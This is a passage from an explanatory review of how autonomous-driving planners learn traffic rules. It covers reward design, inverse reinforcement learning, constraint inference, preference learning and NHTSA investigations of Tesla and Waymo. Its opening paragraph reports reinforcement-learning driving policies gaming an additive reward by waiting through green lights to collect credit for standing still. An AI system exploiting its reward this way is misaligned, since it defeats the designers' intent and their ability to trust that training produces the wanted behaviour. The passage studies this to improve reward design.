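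The new reward was designed after policies exploited a popular additive reward from a planner called Roach. Roach's reward gives the vehicle credit at every step for driving at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to wait through the green light because another red would soon follow and they would again be rewarded for standing still. Most stopped doing this later in training but still drove slowly towards green lights. The new reward gives no credit to a stationary vehicle.

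The new reward gives a policy less guidance early in training, and at first it performed worse. The table shows the average driving score in CARLA. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The *batch size* is the number of samples used for each update of the network.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, additive | 34 | 2 |
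| CaRL, multiplied | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, policies trained on the additive reward got stuck standing still on many routes, which scored well for position and direction. The difference between the best results, 38 against 34, is small. The main benefit of large batches is that many simulators can run in parallel. Increasing the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples raised the score from 31 to 64.

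The final policy scored far above Roach with its original settings (22) and slightly above a planner trained by imitation (62). A rule-based planner scored 73, but it had advance information about which hazard each scene would contain. On nuPlan's validation scenes, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. These scores were just below PDM-Closed's, but CaRL took 14 milliseconds per step, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed. The rule-trained diffusion planner scored 81.4 on the same scenes with reactive traffic.

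For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a small reward for every moment without a serious infraction. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds, and a vehicle that finished its route before the end would otherwise have lost no reward by crashing.

A multiplied penalty can never exceed the points that the vehicle earns for progress while breaking the rule. Suppose the broken-down car stands halfway along a 1-kilometre route worth 100 points, and passing it means driving 40 metres over the solid line. Those 40 metres earn 4 points. The vehicle loses 2 of them with a factor of 0.5 and all 4 with a factor of 0, but waiting would lose it the remaining 50. It therefore passes whatever the factor. To make it wait, the designer has to end the drive when the vehicle crosses the line, as for a collision. A vehicle that stops across the line would lose nothing, so the researchers allow a penalty to continue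 for some time after the breach.

Ending the drive is also a weaker deterrent near the destination. A manoeuvre with a 2% risk of collision lowers the expected reward by 1.2 points when 60% of the route remains, but by only 0.1 points when 5% remains. Rare accidents also remain a problem with this reward. If a collision ends the drive halfway through the route on average, reducing the collision rate from one in a thousand routes to one in a million raises the mean reward by about 0.05 points out of 100, which is far too small a difference to detect during training.

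## Learning rewards and constraints from human driving

Designers who find a reward hard to write can try to learn one from recordings of people driving. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the drivers' actions, and *constraint inference* works out which actions the drivers treated as forbidden. Imitation learning copies the drivers' actions without inferring a reward. All three methods learn from what drivers do, which often differs from what the law requires.

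### Inferring a reward from recorded trajectories

An imitation learner can copy drivers' actions without modeling why they took them. But small errors can carry the vehicle into situations that no recorded driver faced, where the learner has no example to copy. Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, also object that networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands are hard to interpret and offer no assurance of safety. By contrast, an ordinary planner can apply a learned reward in whatever situation the vehicle meets.

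Much of the driving research that they review uses *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. The engineer first chooses *features*, numbers computed from a trajectory, such as the delay or the distance over a line. The reward is a weighted sum of the features $f_i$:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_i \theta_i f_i(\tau)$$

The method assumes that drivers usually choose good trajectories but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a trajectory is

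$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

where the sum covers all the trajectories the driver could have chosen. Of all the probability distributions that reproduce the drivers' average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. The algorithm finds the weights as follows:

1. Compute the average of each feature in the recordings.
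2. Compute the average that the model predicts with its current weights.
3. Add to each weight a small multiple of the recorded average minus the predicted one.
4. Repeat until the two averages match.

Suppose 100 drivers have met the broken-down car and chosen among the three trajectories from the earlier example. All weights start at zero.

| Trajectory | Delay | Over the line | Drivers | Model at the start | After one step | At the end |
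|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 s | 0 m | 20% | 33% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Pass closely | 45 s | 0.8 m | 20% | 33% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Pass widely | 5 s | 2 m | 60% | 33% | 99.3% | 60% |

The drivers' average delay is 24 seconds, and the model first predicts 36.7. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on delay becomes −0.127 per second, which is too strong. The model now predicts that nearly everyone will pass widely and go further over the line than the drivers did, so the next corrections weaken the weight on delay and make the weight on crossing negative. After many smaller steps, the weights settle at about −0.063 per second and −1.18 per metre. One metre over the line then carries the same penalty as 18.75 seconds of delay.

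This exchange rate comes from data, whereas a designer would have had to guess it. But a planner that maximises the learned reward leaves a wide gap every time it passes, even though 40% of the drivers didn't.

Real systems use more features. According to Rezaee and Yadmellat, a 2015 system by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard learned motorway driving styles from features such as acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and the distance between vehicles.

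### Why many rewards fit the same data

A reward of zero for everything makes every trajectory equally good, so in a sense it fits any driving. The maximum-entropy method excludes it by requiring the model to reproduce the drivers' average feature values. Other ambiguities remain, and some matter for traffic rules.

Suppose that at every red light in the recordings, another car is waiting at the line. A driver who ran the light would hit that car. The features "crosses on red" and "hits the car ahead" then have the same value in every trajectory, and only the sum of their weights affects the fit. The algorithm could put all the weight on collisions and none on crossing on red. The vehicle would then stop at red lights behind other cars, but it would have no learned penalty for running the light when it was first in the queue.

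The problem is worse for a rule whose trigger never occurs in the recordings. If they contain no school bus, the feature "passes a stopped school bus" is zero in every recorded trajectory and in every alternative. The recorded and predicted averages are both zero whatever the weight, so step 3 never changes the weight. It keeps its starting value, usually zero, which means the planner does not penalize passing a stopped school bus. Training on the German motorway recordings would likewise leave the weight for keeping an emergency corridor clear unchanged.

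More data reduces this problem, but only slowly for rare situations. An alternative is to plan for the worst reward consistent with the data. In a 2018 method by Huang, Wu, Precup and Cai, summarised by Rezaee and Yadmellat, the vehicle chooses a policy while an imagined adversary chooses the consistent reward under which that policy scores worst. Such a vehicle would probably stay behind the school bus, since some consistent reward penalises passing it. It might also avoid many harmless manoeuvres for the same reason.

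### When most drivers exceed the limit

On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, suppose that drivers average 55 km/h, with a standard deviation of 5. If the features are the speed $v$ and its square, the maximum-entropy reward is, up to a constant,

$$R(v) = -\frac{(v-55)^2}{2 \times 5^2}$$

| Speed | Learned reward | Under a limit of 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | −2 | allowed |
| 50 km/h | −0.5 | allowed |
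| 55 km/h | 0 | forbidden |
| 60 km/h | −0.5 | forbidden |
| 65 km/h | −2 | forbidden |

The learned reward is highest at 55 km/h and equally low at 50 km/h, the legal limit, and 60 km/h. An imitation learner would also end up driving near 55 km/h. A hard constraint excludes all speeds above 50 km/h, however many people drive at them. A planner that combined this constraint with the learned reward would drive at 50 km/h, the allowed speed with the highest reward.

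The choice of features determines how the learned behavior carries over to other roads. Suppose the recorded drivers do 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. If the feature is speed itself, the vehicle will also drive at 55 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, but if the feature is the excess over the posted limit, it will drive at 35 km/h. Recordings from the first road alone fit both versions equally well.

If a developer removed the unlawful recordings before training, about 16% of the drivers in this example would remain, averaging about 47 km/h, so the vehicle would learn from an unusually slow minority. Most of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings broke at least one rule, so removing them would also discard most of the evidence on how people merge and change lanes.

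### What traffic codes leave out

The case for learning from human driving is strongest where the law does not specify a quantity. Rezaee and Yadmellat give the example of a fixed clearance beside parked vehicles, which works on most streets but can leave the planner with no feasible trajectory on a narrow one. Drivers accept a smaller gap there and usually slow down, and recordings contain many examples of the speeds they choose at different gaps. Rezaee and Yadmellat describe the same difficulty for merging, where a preset gap and speed can be impossible to achieve in dense traffic.

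*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists comfort, caution under uncertainty and social norms among the things that are hard to write down because they depend on context. Driving like a person also makes a vehicle easier for pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers to predict. That is an argument even for the learned speed of 55 km/h, since most traffic would catch up with a car travelling at 50.

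Some driving customs seem to need either data or a rule of their own. Esterle and colleagues' planners needed an explicit penalty before they reliably performed zipper merges, whereas recordings of German drivers would have contained many examples.

An algorithm that learns from human driving cannot tell a courtesy from an offence, because letting someone merge and rolling through a stop sign both appear in the data as things that drivers often do. Somebody has to decide which habits the vehicle should adopt, and anyone who lists the habits it should not adopt begins to write rules.

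### Learning what drivers treat as forbidden

A weighted sum of features can also misrepresent drivers who obey a limit. Suppose a different group of drivers treats 1 metre over the line as the limit, and 90% pass the broken-down car closely, 5% wait and 5% pass widely. Maximum-entropy learning can reproduce these shares only with weights of about +0.41 per second of delay and +11.4 per metre over the line. These positive weights imply that the drivers like both being late and crossing the line. The reward fits the three trajectories perfectly, but a planner that used it elsewhere would drive slowly on the wrong side of the road.

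This happens because no sensible fixed weights on delay and distance make the close pass the best choice. Requiring both weights to be negative would prevent the absurd reward, but the model would then fail to reproduce what the drivers did.

Constraint inference assumes that the reward is known and infers what must have been forbidden. Rezaee and Yadmellat build on a 2020 method by Scobee and Sastry, which starts with no constraints and repeats three steps. It finds the best behaviour under the known reward and the current constraints, identifies which of the actions the drivers never take is most common in that behaviour, and adds that action to the constraints.

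On the blocked street, if the known reward is minus the delay and we ignore the few drivers who passed widely, the best trajectory is the wide pass, with a delay of 5 seconds. Drivers avoided it, so the method forbids it. The next best is the close pass, which drivers did use, so the method stops. It has recovered the limit from the same data from which the learned reward came out wrong.

The original method counts visits to a fixed set of states, which suits a grid better than a motorway. Rezaee and Yadmellat, who worked at Huawei, adapted it to continuous traffic with recordings from the US-101 motorway in the NGSIM dataset:

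1. For each recorded scene, a planner generates 91 trajectories, from 7 positions across the road and 13 speeds between 0 and 24 m/s. It discards those that the current constraint forbids and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The cost favours smooth motion, a speed near the limit and a position near the vehicle's lane.
2. The software labels everything the human driver did as allowed.
3. It labels the planner's choice as forbidden wherever that choice looks unlike the recordings. A network trained to compress and rebuild images of the recorded scenes makes this judgement, since it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly.
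4. A second network learns to predict the labels and becomes the new constraint.

In the final test, the planner's trajectory led to a collision in 0.5% of cases and left the road in 0.3%. In another 1.6%, the learned constraint ruled out every candidate, so the planner had no trajectory. Rezaee and Yadmellat call the constraints rather restrictive. Each test covered a single plan, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the planned car did. The results are encouraging for an early method, but a planner with a collision in one plan out of 200 is far from usable on a road. Rezaee and Yadmellat also didn't compare the method with a learned reward.

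One advantage they claim is that engineers can change the cost function without retraining. That seems only partly true. The software looks for forbidden behaviour only where the cost function leads the planner, so a new cost function that put more weight on speed could favour manoeuvres that the software had never checked.

The method also picks up drivers' illegal habits. Because step 2 labels all human driving as allowed, the method can't learn to forbid an offence that many drivers commit. The planner aims for the posted speed limit only because an engineer wrote that into its cost function. Step 3 could even teach the constraint network to forbid lawful driving. On a road where almost nobody obeys the limit, the planner's lawful speed wouldn't match the recordings, so the network would learn to forbid it.

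### A learned constraint against a learned reward

Geng and colleagues learn a softer kind of limit. Their model scores each small step of a trajectory, from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \propto e^{-\phi(s_t,\,s_{t+1})}$$

The function $\phi$ is never negative and is low for steps that human drivers often take. The planner must keep $\phi$ at or below 0.05 at every step. It must also satisfy constraints that the researchers set by hand, including a top speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² and a gap of 10 metres to the vehicle in front. Within these limits, it can minimise travel time, distance, energy or jerk.

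A threshold of 0.05 is strict if the most typical step has a $\phi$ of zero, because every step must then be at least 95% as likely as that one. Applied to the speeds in the earlier example, such a constraint would allow only 53.4 to 56.6 km/h and forbid driving at the legal limit of 50. Learning a constraint instead of a reward therefore doesn't protect against unlawful habits, and it stops the planner from trading them off against other goals.

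The printed training formula treats the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one as a constant, although that factor depends on $\phi$. If training followed the formula literally, the best solution would be a $\phi$ of zero everywhere, which forbids nothing, so the actual training presumably does something beyond this formula.

The researchers trained the model on drone recordings from the inD dataset and tested it on inD, highD and rounD, which cover intersections, motorways and roundabouts. They compared DRIVE with a conventional search, a constrained reinforcement learner and a method based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. DRIVE had the lowest average violation rate, succeeded 86% of the time and never broke the learned constraint.

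That perfect score is weak evidence of good driving, because the researchers counted violations with the same function $\phi$ that their planner had to satisfy. A planner that enforces $\phi \le 0.05$ will have zero violations whether or not $\phi$ describes good driving. Not all of the other constraints are traffic rules, either. The one that the conventional search broke most often, in up to 32% of cases, only requires each position to follow from the previous position and speed.

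The comparison also changes several things at once, since DRIVE has a different planner and hand-written limits as well as a learned constraint. A fairer test would learn a reward and a constraint from the same recordings, give each to the same planner, and count violations with independently written formulas. Without such a test, the best argument for learned constraints is the theoretical point that a weighted sum can't represent every limit that people obey.

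### Traffic violations on public roads

US regulators have investigated two companies whose vehicles broke traffic laws in ways that human drivers also do. The public documents don't support blaming these violations on the recordings of human driving that the software may have learned from.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. A "rolling stop" feature let them pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if the software detected no moving road users nearby and several other conditions held. The law requires a full stop, and Tesla switched the feature off with a software update. Many drivers also roll through stop signs, but the recall is not evidence that the cars learned to do so from data, because the behavior was a feature with stated conditions.

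The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a wider inquiry into almost 2.9 million Teslas in October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), which opened the inquiry, covers 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. The most common reports concern cars that entered intersections on red or moved into an oncoming lane. Some allege that a car crossed a double yellow line while going straight. FSD requires an attentive driver, who remains legally responsible, so NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

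In some cases the car apparently stopped at the red light and then set off. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article on the inquiry, says investigators took this as a sign that the fault might lie in the software's decisions rather than in its detection of the light. NHTSA's opening document doesn't draw that inference. It includes complaints that the car displayed the wrong signal, and it lists detection among the issues to examine. Two months later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla what the software had perceived and planned in each incident, and added violations at railway crossings to the inquiry.

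By September 2026 the number of reports had risen to about 80, according to Sina. The inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall. In October 2026 the agency also began to consider a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026). The evidence in the petition consists of three video links, and NHTSA has not decided whether to grant it.

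In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes a conflict between two requirements. The vehicles must stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but they also have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While a vehicle waited, its software could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

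The feature that moves a vehicle out of the way and the one that keeps it stopped for a bus had worked together until August 2025, when Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software more often classified the vehicle as obstructing someone. Waymo has since changed the software so that it no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. It could have done this with a ranking, a weight, a hard limit or a retrained network, and the filing doesn't specify which. The filing does show that a change in prediction can reverse which of two rules prevails, even if nobody edits either rule.

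Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a later case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin was the first to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", so the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A system that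 learned only from recordings of that street would have learned that passing is normal.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but NHTSA has not yet found that the update failed.

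## Learning rewards and rule priorities from human judgements

Recordings contain only manoeuvres that somebody has driven. Researchers can also simulate two trajectories, show people videos of both and ask which is better. People can then judge a car that drives past a stopped school bus, or one that hits a pedestrian, without anybody having to drive that way. However, *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) points out that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation.

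### From choices to a reward

Most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each trajectory a reward $R$, and the probability that a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories in the sum. The loss for each answer is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss.

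Suppose 100 people compare two trajectories for the blocked street, and 73 prefer waiting to the wide pass.

| $R(\text{wait}) - R(\text{wide pass})$ | Predicted share for waiting | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.86 |

A difference of about 1 fits best. A larger difference fits worse because the model then assigns too low a probability to the answers of the 27 people who disagreed.

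Suppose 73% also prefer the close pass to waiting. Rewards of 2 for the close pass, 1 for waiting and 0 for the wide pass fit both sets of answers. But a planner also needs rewards for trajectories nobody has judged, so it must compute them from features. If the only features are delay and distance over the line, the weights that fit are +0.2 per second of delay and +5 per metre over the line, which are as absurd as those learned from the recorded drivers. Sensible weights fit if the second feature is only the distance over the line beyond 1 metre, but then the designer has already written the limit into the model.

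### The Reasonable Crowd study

Helou and colleagues, most of them at Motional, tested a written rulebook and several learned models on the same human judgements. They built 92 simulated traffic scenarios with 576 trajectories through them. Sixty-five annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos and picked the one that showed more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. The scenarios had sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users didn't react to the car.

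Fourteen rules covered matters such as collisions, clearance from pedestrians and vehicles, yielding, the speed limit and driving on the correct side of the road. The average trajectory broke four of them. Experts had ranked the rules in a rulebook without seeing the data, leaving a few pairs unranked. The learned models received the same violation scores as the rulebook, so they differed from it only in how they traded off one rule against another.

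The rulebook couldn't rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because one trajectory came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right. For these pairs, the researchers used a small decision tree trained on the annotators' answers. They counted a model as correct if it chose the trajectory with the higher Bradley–Terry score, and tested the learned models only on scenarios not used to train them.

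| Model | All pairs | Majority of 60% or less | Majority above 90% | Annotators who beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% | 71% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% | 76% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% | 77% |

The researchers trained several models to compare with the rulebook. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the violations, and a random forest takes a majority vote among many decision trees. They also trained a Bayesian network, two support vector machines and a neural network. The rulebook was 78.9% accurate on the pairs it could rank by itself. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time, so no model had much room to do better. The researchers concluded that the rulebook performed comparably to all the interpretable learned models.

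The random forest's lead of 3.9 points over the rulebook amounts to about 66 of the 1,682 pairs. The lead was 6.5 points where people nearly agreed, so it doesn't come only from predicting close votes. But the random forest's decisions are hard to explain, while a developer can usually explain the rulebook's choice in one sentence by saying that the rejected trajectory breaks a more important rule than the chosen one.

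The learned models can also make mistakes that the rulebook excludes. In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle, which matches the rulebook's ranking. The random forest and the logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, although about 14% of all pairs involved a collision. Logistic regression is easy to read, but that evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between these models, because a mistake about a pedestrian's life lowers it by only 0.06 points, as much as a mistake about lane etiquette.

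### Where people disagreed with the rulebook

Some disagreements came from badly chosen numbers. In one scenario, the rulebook required the car to change lanes to leave more room for pedestrians on the pavement, but none of the 14 annotators agreed. In another, the rulebook gave a higher rank to a car that passed pedestrians on the road at a greater distance but much faster, while all but one of 34 annotators preferred the slower car. Other disagreements revealed missing rules, such as giving way to somebody on a pedestrian crossing.

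One disagreement concerned the ranking itself. One trajectory passed much too close to a vehicle on the right, and the other went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook places staying on the correct side above clearance, so it ranked the first trajectory higher, but all 14 annotators chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule when it is smaller than a threshold learned from data, which is similar to the tolerances Wongpiromsarn later proposed.

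Chang and colleagues' own grouped rulebook reached 80.9% accuracy on these judgements, or 81.8% after they tuned thresholds such as the required clearance. They also tried a different formula for the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road, checking only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline. This changed the verdict on 69 pairs and lowered accuracy by two points, so the formula for a single rule can matter about as much as tuning all the thresholds.

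Preferences can also set the ranking. Chang and colleagues kept safety at the top and swapped the other groups of rules as long as each swap improved agreement with the annotators. Using a separate ranking for each scenario raised the accuracy to about 86%. They appear to have tuned and scored these rankings on the same pairs, so the figure probably overstates how well the rankings would work in a new scenario. A regulator can still read the resulting ranking and reject it. In one scenario where pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default ranking favoured swerving away, but people preferred the car to hold its course. The researchers suggest that a rule should distinguish whether the car or somebody else closed the gap.

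### Setting weights inside a fixed rule

Drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop to a full one, although it is illegal. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore let preferences adjust the weights inside an STL formula but never the formula itself. In *weighted STL*, the robustness of "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" is

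$$r = \min(w_1\, r_\varphi,\ w_2\, r_\psi), \qquad w_1, w_2 > 0$$

"Or" takes the larger of the weighted values instead, and "always" and "eventually" have one weight for each time step.

This example uses an invented rule that requires the car to stay below 50 km/h and at least a metre from parked cars. The two middle columns give the margin by which each trajectory satisfies each requirement.

| Trajectory | Speed (km/h) | Gap (m) | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 0.1 and 1 |
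|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower and closer | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faster and wider | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Speeding, widest | −1 | 3 | −1 | −0.1 |

The faster lawful trajectory ranks first with equal weights, and the slower one ranks first with the other weights. The speeding trajectory ranks last in both cases, and would with any positive weights, because multiplying a negative number by a positive one leaves it negative. The same holds for every operator in the formula, so a trajectory that breaks the rule can never outrank one that keeps it with some margin.

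The software looks for weights that give the preferred trajectory in each pair the higher robustness. If no weights fit every answer, it fits as many as it can. No weights can fit a user's preference for a rolling stop, so that answer cannot make the rolling stop rank higher. Karagulle and colleagues prove that weights between 0 and 1 are enough, which lets them draw 1,000 random sets and keep the best. A gradient method was much slower and no more accurate.

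A full stop needs special handling because standard robustness for "speed equals zero" can never be positive, so every lawful stop would score zero and the weights would have no effect. The researchers replace the condition with a variable that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity otherwise. The other parts of the formula then rank the lawful stops.

Eight people each judged 50 pairs of lawful trajectories for a stop sign and 50 for a pedestrian crossing. The table shows how often each method predicted choices it hadn't trained on. The last two columns show how often each method preferred a lawful trajectory to an unlawful one in a separate stop sign test, which used one participant's answers.

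| Method | Stop sign | Crossing | Lawful preferred, trained on lawful pairs only | Lawful preferred, unlawful examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The methods perform about equally well on ordinary preferences. When a model trained on lawful driving is tested on unlawful driving, however, the two standard methods did worse than chance. Weighted STL scores 100% by construction, so that figure confirms the proof and isn't really a finding about people.

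The guarantee covers only the comparison between keeping a rule and breaking it. If every available trajectory breaks a rule, the learned weights determine which violation is least bad. With the example's weights of 0.1 and 1, driving 5 km/h too fast would count as less serious than driving a metre too close, although the user expressed preferences only about lawful driving. A planner would still need a ranking of violations for such cases.

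In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replace the random search with a mixed-integer programme that finds the best weights. Nested formulas multiply weights, and taking logarithms turns these products into sums that a standard solver can handle. The method also learns from rankings and demonstrations, and the researchers tried it on robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

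### Planners tuned on preferences

Recent work applies preferences to large neural planners. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. If $a_w$ is the preferred trajectory in a pair and $a_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{ref}(a_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{ref}(a_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the planner gives to a trajectory, $\pi_{ref}$ is the same probability before tuning, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the planner may move from where it started. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{ref})$ as the reward. Suppose the planner gives waiting a probability of 20% and the wide pass 40%, and the rater prefers waiting. With $\beta = 0.1$, swapping the two probabilities lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

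The formula does not require a human rater. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving methods of this kind differ mainly in how they construct the pairs and adapt the loss.

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scorer to pick a preferred and a rejected trajectory from the 1,024 that its planner proposes for each scene. The preferred trajectory has the best combination of NAVSIM's rule-based score and closeness to the human driver's trajectory. The rejected one is also close to the human's but has a very low rule-based score, so the planner learns to avoid trajectories that resemble human driving but are dangerous.

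| NAVSIM measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 97.9 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 97.3 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Progress | 84.0 | 84.3 | 87.5 |
| Overall | 88.8 | 90.0 | 94.8 |

Compliance improved slightly without any loss of progress. But the researchers used the same score to generate the preferences and to test the planner, and this version of the score has no term for speed limits or traffic lights. They did not ask people which trajectory was better. The human recordings still helped. When the researchers trained the planner on the rule-based score alone, without DPO, its collision score was 95.3 instead of 97.9.

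The "human feedback" in *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is also indirect. Its reward measures how closely a plan matches recorded human trajectories in a chosen driving style.

Waymo has collected direct ratings of trajectories in rare situations, such as a scooter rider falling into the road. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips of such situations. For each clip used in evaluation, trained raters scored three possible trajectories from 0 to 10. Starting from 10, they deducted 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when several faults occurred together. An illegal trajectory with no other fault therefore scores 8, the same as a lawful one that brakes unnecessarily and progresses inefficiently.

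The *rater feedback score* compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones. At normal speeds, a plan gets a rated trajectory's full score if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of it after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Beyond those distances, the score falls quickly to a minimum of 4. A plan could end up 1.5 metres to the left of a trajectory rated 10, across a solid line, and still score 10. This tolerance makes sense for judging a manoeuvre as a whole, but it makes the score nearly useless for checking whether a plan obeys lane rules.

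Developers now train directly on this score. Poutine, which scored highest in 2025 with 7.99, used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with 16 trajectories per scene, two for each of eight intended manoeuvres.

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the best of 12 trajectories in each scene, which gave 11 pairs per scene for DPO. The paper compared these with pairs from Waymo's human ratings.

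| Training | Who chose the pairs | Rater feedback score | Average distance from the top-rated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | – | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO only | Gemini | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | – | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then DPO | people | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then DPO | Gemini | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a path that people had rated highly. Gemini's pairs then raised the score more than the human pairs did, perhaps because there were 11 per scene instead of 3. The human pairs, however, brought the planner closer to the top-rated path. The paper reports no measure of rule compliance, so it is unclear whether training changed how well the planner follows traffic rules.

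*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training a model on symbolic versions of Highway Code rules and reporting violations of each one. The violation rate for safe speed began at 2–3%, and the best method kept it below 0.1% for most of training. Following distance remained difficult for every method, a difference between rules that a single preference score would not show.

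### Raters who approve of illegal driving

The obvious objection to learning from human judgements is that people may approve of driving that the law forbids. The annotators who unanimously accepted a small excursion onto the wrong side of the road were asked whether the driving was reasonable, not whether it was lawful.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) is weaker evidence for this worry than it first appears, because its annotator was mostly rejecting a rule stricter than the law. NAVSIM's extended score penalises a car for being more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, which is usually lawful. The annotator preferred the human trajectory to the alternative in 91.7% of the 663 cases that traded lane keeping against progress, including cases where the driver moved over to pass a stopped vehicle. Across all 1,166 test pairs, the score matched the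 annotator's preference only 41.4% of the time.

The evidence is also narrow. The researchers picked cases where they expected the score to fail, and the paper's main author was the only annotator. *DriveJudge* (2026), which reuses 862 of the pairs, describes the labels differently, as choices that GPT-4 made and people verified.

Defenders of preference learning can reply that preferences should decide only what the rules leave open. *HAVA* (2025) combines written safety and legal norms with social norms learned from data. The policy that used only the data began speeding, as people in the data did, while the one that used only the written norms accelerated aggressively. The combined policy never broke the written norms and followed as many of the learned ones as it could.

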